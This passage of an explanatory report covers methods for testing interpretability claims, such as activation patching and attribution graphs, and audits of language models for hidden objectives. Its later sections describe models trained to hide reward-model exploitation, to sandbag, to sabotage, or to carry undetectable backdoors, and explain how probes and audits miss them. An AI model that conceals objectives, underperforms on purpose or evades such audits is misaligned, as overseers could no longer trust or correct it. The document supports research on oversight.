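An outsider with full weights can test all four claims about a finished model but cannot determine when the feature formed. Having both the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 helps a little, because if the country direction is already in the base model, post-training did not create it. Determining whether it appeared early or late in pretraining requires checkpoints.

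Frozen weights do not show which training data produced a feature. A feature viewer may list the texts that activate a "France" latent most strongly, but these show only what the finished model responds to. The model might never have seen those texts in training, and might have learned the feature from different ones.

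## Testing claims about circuits

The circuit claim in the France example was that parts of attention in layers 14 and 17 bring the country to the last position, where the network in layer 20 converts it into a capital. This combines three claims. First, the components are sufficient, so the model should still answer "Paris" if nothing else in it carries information about the country. Second, they are necessary, so the answer should change if they stop working. Third, they perform the stated steps, so the parts in layers 14 and 17 should move the country, not just a signal that a place name comes next. Testing any of these means changing activations, which requires weight access or a remote tool that allows the same interventions.

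### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted prompt). The researcher scores each run by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the score is 3.0 for the clean prompt and −1.0 for the corrupted one. The researcher then runs the Italian prompt again, but replaces the output of one component with the output it gave for France, and the score rises to 2.0. The normalized effect is

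(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it restored the whole difference. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). The two tests can give opposite results when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, as with the duplicate nodes A and B described earlier. Restoring one of them then has an effect of 1, but corrupting only one has no effect.

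Researchers can also ablate a component, which means setting its output to zero or to an average. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows how setting activations to zero can mislead. The study picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But giving the chosen neurons the values they had on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the experiment provides no evidence that they carried information about France in particular.

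### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are parts of the attention step that move information independently of one another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

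Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 heads in seven groups. "Duplicate token" heads detect the second "John". "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where "name mover" heads copy "Mary" rather than "John".

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested whether the circuit was sufficient by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" averaged 3.56 in the full model. The circuit fell short of this by 0.46, so it recovered 87 percent of the difference, a measure called *faithfulness*. The test left the networks between the attention steps intact, so the circuit is sufficient only when combined with them.

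The researchers also found evidence for the individual steps. In a test of copying, the name movers scored above 95 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, the name movers' attention to "John" increased.

In the test of need, knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues added these "backup" heads to the circuit and then tried a harder test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. The effects were roughly equal for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something the model could use.

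The proposed mechanism also predicts that repeating "Mary" will cause mistakes, since the model is supposed to rule out repeated names. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. Anyone with logit access could repeat this test, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

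### Why the 87 percent depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, and cutting individual connections between components instead gave much higher scores. Scores fell when activations were replaced with those from another prompt rather than with averages, and also when heads were ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0 percent or above 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

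The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80 percent. The percentages for the individual prompts are 50 and 200, which average 125 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average score can still fail to match the model on many of them.

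Their explanation is that the ablation partly determines the task. Averages over similar sentences preserve what those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next. Zeros remove that information too, so a circuit tested with zeros must also include the mechanism that makes the model output a name.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation, meaning what a test replaces activations with, can change whether a circuit looks correct. They used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs instead of training. In earlier tests, three automatic search methods seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits. The searches replaced activations with those from other inputs, but the "correct" circuits included connections that matter only when activations are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both,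 all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only if researchers report the prompts, ablation and metric, which also lets anyone with the weights repeat the measurement.

### How attribution graphs work

A single attention head may do several unrelated jobs, so researchers at Anthropic built circuits out of features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces an *attribution graph* for one prompt and one output token.

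They first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a network's output from the activations going into it. Its features can therefore stand in for the network's computation. In the version Anthropic used, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's network and all later ones. The prediction for layer l is

ŷₗ = Dₗ₁a₁ + Dₗ₂a₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

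where aₖ lists the feature strengths at layer k and the matrix Dₗₖ converts them into a contribution to layer l.

A *replacement model* keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces all of its networks with the transcoder's predictions. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80 percent confident, so this figure applies to fairly hard cases.

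To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the prediction differs from the real output. If a network outputs 5 and the features predict 4.2, the error term is 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns (which positions each head reads from) and the rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The adjusted replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Large error terms mean the features leave much of the computation unexplained.

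With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times a weight. A feature with strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to the other feature's input, and the total input is the sum of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Pruning removes the least influential ones, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20 percent of the explained behavior. This still leaves hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

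The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing a group of features should change later features and the model's answer as predicted. Some of this agreement is automatic because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Effects on the model's final output are therefore the best evidence.

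Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why heads attend to one token rather than another. For the France prompt, a graph could show information about the country reaching the last position, but not why the heads attended to "France".

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum and led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

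When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They made a graph for this conversation too, and found the same features as in the first one. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label says, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and a general disruption would be unlikely to produce that digit.

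A similar experiment used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that skipped the Texas step.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects the researchers' own judgment of what was satisfying, so it is not an accuracy rate. They also caution that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that certain mechanisms exist than that Claude usually works in these ways.

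### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, so readers could check whether the simplified diagrams left out important paths. They could also check the feature labels against examples from public text. For addition, plots showed how strongly each feature responded to each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so readers could see whether the last-digit feature responded only to 36+59. People with text-only access to the model could ask it to add and to explain its method.

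Outsiders did not have Claude's weights or the transcoder, however, so they could not make a graph for a new prompt or repeat the interventions. They could see that a feature was active for a different sum but could not suppress it to see whether the answer changed. They also could not study the prompts that gave no insight, which might have revealed different mechanisms. Publishing the graphs made the reasoning easier to examine, but the main causal tests still depended on Anthropic's measurements.

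### Repeating the method on open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and a website for exploring them. According to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the library can also set features to any value and measure how the output changes. It requires a transcoder trained for the model being studied. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for Gemma 3, so users of that model don't have to train their own.

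Outsiders can then run the kinds of tests they could not run on Claude. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Qwen3-32B a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". Goodfire used an attribution graph to pick out 18 "Lion King" neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24 percent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91 percent.

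*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested the same kind of claim on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using its own riddles and groups of 12 neurons. Each riddle had two steps, such as from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. The study copied activations from a question about only the first step into the full riddle. In 26 of 32 cases, the model's reply then began with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Copying activations for random neurons never had this effect.

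A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so the study could test all of them. For the *Lion King* riddle, 4 neurons were enough to make Qwen prefer "Simba", compared with 8 for Llama and 7 for Gemma. Across all riddles, the full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to reverse it. Activations from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. These neurons clearly influence the answer, but the experiment does not show that they make up a unique "Simba" circuit.

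This shows that outsiders who have a model's weights can test how well a circuit claim holds up. It does not replicate the Claude results, since the models, tasks and components all differ.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues argue that the usual tests do not single out one explanation of a network, even when researchers know everything about it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results.

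A search of every possible circuit in a network found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every unit that were consistent with the units' activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. For every match, they changed a step of the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, and both gave the same output.

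The researchers' standards for a good explanation allowed too many answers. More access would not have helped, because they already had all the weights and could test every input.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models are far larger than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so their size could increase the number of explanations while their range of tasks reduces it. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model to find out which effect is larger.

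*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) replies that explanations can't be unique, because the same computation can be described in more or less detail, and proposes testing whether two interpretations are equivalent. This is a sensible way to deal with harmless differences in description, but it does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues. They held the level of detail fixed and counted explanations as conflicting only if the explanations gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

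### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two mostly separate circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test sentence.

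This shows that neither circuit is the only sufficient one, but it is weaker evidence that the full model uses both. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though 1,193 connections of the second circuit remained. Accuracy may have fallen because the removed connections that the circuits shared were important, or because the rest of the model interfered. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits and report that the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as more were found, which is evidence against an essential shared core.

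Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The circuits differed between tokens that were common in the training data and tokens that were rare, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. They also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference.

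In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this explains the variation in general. He tested the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published methods. He then used fixed rules to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, such as "the behavior depends mainly on a few components in late layers." Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement pointed to early layers and the second most common to late ones. The circuits also differed in function, so Mahale rejects the view that they were one mechanism described in different ways.

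More than half of the combinations produced no usable circuit, and about half of the rest used the same metric. Even with the metric fixed, 59 percent of pairs disagreed. This fell to 27 percent when only circuits of the same size were compared, and only on which layers they pointed to. Random circuits disagreed 38 percent of the time on that comparison, so the discovered circuits contain some information.

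These findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the input tokens and kept the analysis the same, while Mahale changed the analysis. Circuits may function fairly consistently across similar inputs but depend heavily on how researchers define and test them. Both studies used small models and simple tasks, so their results may not hold for a model the size of Claude.

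*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but less consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees for a related problem, where small changes to the examples used in a search produce a different circuit.

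A claim that certain components are sufficient on stated prompts, under a stated ablation, can still be true despite all of these results. To show that those components are *the* circuit for a task, researchers need to search for rival circuits under other reasonable settings. A published graph shows only one candidate, so outsiders need the weights, or equivalent remote access, to run that search.

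## Testing claims that a model lacks a hidden property

A researcher can show that a model has a feature for countries by finding one direction and testing it well. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is harder, because the researcher would have to rule out every form the objective could take without knowing which components would carry it or which prompts would bring it out. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it would probably have found a hidden objective if the model had one.

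Concealment makes the problem worse, because a model that hides an objective will pass the same test as a model that doesn't have one.

### The audit-gap argument

Seth and Sankarapu build an argument about regulation on this difficulty. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Laws and guidelines adopted between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists the first steps towards loss of control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
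2. Independent examiners can produce almost no evidence except from the model's behavior.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same behavioral record as a model that never had it.
4. So the evidence examiners can produce does not establish that a hidden objective is absent.

They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to test claims that a model lacks a hidden property and the access examiners have. They consider behavioral tests sufficient for narrower claims, such as those about limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

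The third premise holds only if concealment is complete. A model that conceals its objective imperfectly will sometimes reveal it, so finding no sign of a hidden objective is some evidence that the model lacks one. Defenders of behavioral testing make a similar point, and note that aviation regulators also act on probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions aircraft encounter, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

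Their evidence for the first premise is thin. They list 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments but checked only four against the primary text, relying on secondary sources for the rest. According to their own table, all seven main cases accept behavioral evidence, sometimes with documentation. That internal evidence is needed is therefore their own judgment of what the claims would require, and a developer might comply with the law without it. They do distinguish what satisfies the law from what an examiner can verify. For the second premise, they rated access under voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before outside assessors began working inside OpenAI.

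### Their proposal for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to support important safety claims with three kinds of internal evidence, which an examiner would reproduce. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. The developer would supply a linear probe that recognizes such requests, an activation-patching result that identifies components the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

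An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, such as requiring the probe to score a random relevant prompt above a random irrelevant one at least 95 percent of the time. The examiner would rerun everything on secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed to reproduce. The rerun would be limited to perhaps one day of computing on an H100 processor.

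Nobody has run this pilot. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small-scale patching feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching for models above 405 billion. More importantly, the example concerns something the model does rather than something it lacks. Their protocol accepts only claims that an examiner can decide using held-out test cases. "This model has no hidden objective" doesn't obviously qualify, because nobody knows which cases would reveal one. The proposal may therefore improve evidence about refusals without helping to test the claims of absence that motivated it.

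### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting a property and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade replies during training, even by exploiting errors in those programs. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read replies.

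*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team with text-only access failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data.

The text-only team's failure is weaker evidence for the value of weight access than it looks. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the text-only team. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which of them mattered.

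Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version of the game that researchers could repeat many times, with AI agents in place of the human teams. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and data analysis found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the results may be unrepresentative.

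Searching the training data requires full-run access, not just weight access. The search may also have worked unusually well here because the data included documents describing the behavior. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents.

### Whether internal tools beat good prompting

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each behavior, they trained one model on documents describing it and another on conversations demonstrating it. They then made two versions of each model, using a different method to teach each version not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final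 guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which did not use the weights, raised this to 58.0 percent. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools, which made the target write the user's next message or continue a partly written reply, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

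Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with documents and the weaker method of discouraging confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained with the stronger method. One steering method, meant to make models more honest, did worse than chat alone because it made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these confessions.

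Internal tools can help an agent find a hidden behavior, such as skepticism of AI regulation. On one model, the agent found this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 using sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to AI governance. But with prompting tools, it found the skepticism in 15 runs.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking on models that kept a secret, such as the user's gender. Internal tools helped, but text-based ones did best in every setting. However, many of the text-based tools need more than a chat window, because they control the start of a reply or make the model write the user's turn, and many services don't offer an interface for this.

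In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such results. An internal tool adds little if the model will describe its hidden rule when prompted in the right way. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, and taught some to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

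When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly tracked which facts were in the prompt. Internal tools therefore helped only slightly in the situation that matters most for concealment, even though the rules were very simple.

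### What a clean result is worth

AuditBench measures how often a search finds a hidden behavior that is present. An examiner who used the best tool and declared a model clean whenever the search failed would wrongly clear a model that has one of the 14 behaviors 42 percent of the time. A clean result is therefore at most 2.4 times (1 / 0.42) as likely for a model without the behavior as for one with it. It would lower an examiner's estimate of the chance of such a behavior from 20 percent to about 10 percent. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, so a clean result would lower the same estimate only to about 16 percent.

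These are best cases, because they assume the search never wrongly flags a clean model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models sandbagged.

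In the first phase, this team could read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. Seth and Sankarapu cite earlier work in which probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Probes may do much worse when someone has prepared a model to make them inaccurate.

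In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training may therefore be more useful for measuring what a model can do than for deciding whether it had been hiding anything.

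Behavioral testing has also had a clear success. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed two harmless models with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor read reports and transcripts from an automated testing agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent itself had flagged only one of the saboteurs in its reports.

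None of the saboteur models was trained to hide its sabotage, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do hide it. The auditor was also much more confident that sabotage was present in the saboteurs than that it was absent from the harmless models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur, but could say only that it was below 50 percent for the harmless models.

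### How planted behaviors differ from natural ones

All these success rates come from planted behaviors, and nobody has a comparable set of hidden objectives that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behavior, says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones.

Planting a property in a model can leave traces that make it too easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed a planted one, because of quirks in the documents used to train it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares what earlier studies of planted behaviors measured. For the 2025 auditing game, it lists only how often the model showed the behavior, not whether its activations still looked natural.

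Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four internal tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

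The oracle revealed the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by copying another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original preference tuning, the most realistic of the seven methods. A tool's success rate therefore depends on both the tool and how the quirk was planted, and the more realistic methods often gave worse results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

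Sandbagging that a model was directly trained to do could be harder to detect than sandbagging it chose. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can produce sandbagging without any written reasoning, whereas a model that chose to sandbag might reveal its plan in a chain of thought. But a model that chose to sandbag might also adapt to resist the examiner, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

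### Planted behaviors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results showing that some searches for backdoors must fail, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows its key change a model's output by slightly altering the input.

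Anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm limited to queries, as with text-only and similar access, can find an input on which the altered and original versions differ. For two particular ways of training simple networks, no efficient algorithm can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even with access to the full network, including its weights, and the training data.

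The second result is much narrower than the first. It doesn't cover the ordinary training of language models, and it concerns a deliberate attacker rather than an objective that emerged by accident. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to other networks and language models, but only under stronger assumptions and when the developer scrambles the finished model.

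*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples of triggers as the attacker used can work out the rule that activates it. This is useful after an attack has been discovered. But an examiner who wants to know whether a model has any backdoor has no such examples, and the proof doesn't cover detection.

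### What weight access adds

An examiner with the weights can look for a hidden objective that doesn't appear in the model's replies, and can train the model to bring out abilities it doesn't show. If the developer also supplies an earlier version, the examiner can compare the two to look for what changed. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results from such comparisons, but they note that many advanced models have no natural version to compare with. A comparison also can't find a property that both versions share.

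Weight access can support an absence claim that specifies the property, the search method and how often that method has succeeded in tests, such as "a method that finds nine in ten planted backdoors of this type found none in this model". That detection rate applies to accidental objectives only if they resemble planted ones. Weight access can't give examiners a complete list of objectives to look for, and it can't rule out the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues where the conditions for those backdoors hold. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their own proposal may fail, and write that regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove if examiners can't reproduce internal evidence reliably enough.

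## Testing claims about how structure forms during training

In the France example, the development claim was that a circuit appeared within a short stretch of pretraining, around the fifty-billionth token. Finished weights carry no dates, so testing this means examining checkpoints. How many checkpoints a test needs, and whether checkpoints are enough, depends on which of four claims the researcher is making:

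| Claim | What a test needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit appeared around a given point | Checkpoints before and after that point | The circuit is present well before it or missing well after it |
| It appeared suddenly | Many checkpoints close together | Partly formed versions at a long series of checkpoints |
| It appeared before a capability | Close checkpoints from several runs with different random seeds | The capability comes first in some runs |
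| It caused the capability to appear | The ability to alter training | The capability appears on schedule in runs where the circuit can't form |

### How finely Pythia can date a change

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models made for studying how structure forms during training. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved before training, at ten steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

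Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If the France circuit is missing at step 23,000 and complete at step 24,000, it formed between 48.2 and 50.3 billion tokens, which fits the claimed date. But it might have taken all 1,000 steps or only ten, and these two checkpoints can't show which.

Someone with enough computing power could fill the gap by resuming training at step 23,000 and saving the weights every ten steps. This would repeat only 0.7 percent of the run, and Biderman and colleagues supply a tool that reproduces every batch in its original order. An exact replay would also need the training program's running averages of past gradients, which are not part of the weights.

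### Induction heads

The best-known claim about development concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each position about the previous token. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position that followed the first "Mrs", which contains "Dursley", and raises the logit for "Dursley". Because the induction head uses the earlier head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

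Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, with one run per model. To identify induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's logit.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, in-context learning, measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. After the change, the multi-layer models also predicted "Potter" less well when "Mrs Potter" first appeared after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", which is the mistake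 one would expect from induction heads.

The evidence that the change was sudden is much better for the small models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each, about 50 million tokens apart, and some 40 of these fell between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, when the change happened. They also studied six models of up to 13 billion parameters, but had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, with the step number doubling from one snapshot to the next. The four smallest of the six had snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell between 2.5 and 5 billion. Pythia also has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000.

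### Circuits that replace their parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included the indirect-object task and one in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models. Name movers, the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task.

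That range contains only three checkpoints, so it is hard to tell "during" from "just before". The search method also makes claims about order hard to test. It looks for the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80 percent of the model's performance, and Tigges and colleagues note that circuits found while performance is still poor are generally not meaningful. So a circuit defined this way can't appear before the capability. Testing the order requires a measure that doesn't depend on the task, such as the random-token test for induction heads.

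Individual heads changed function during training while performance on the tasks stayed stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the head that contributed most to continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost this function while another head gained it.

The model's method for the indirect-object task also stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how far the model relied on each of three steps in the circuit, and the scores were generally above 50 percent at every checkpoint they tested after the circuit formed. So a claim that the model uses this method may hold for most of a training run, even if a claim about a particular head holds for only a tenth of it.

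Structure formed at similar points in training across model sizes, but all the models saw the same data in the same order, so the similarity can't show whether a different order would change the timing.

### Repeating the run with other seeds

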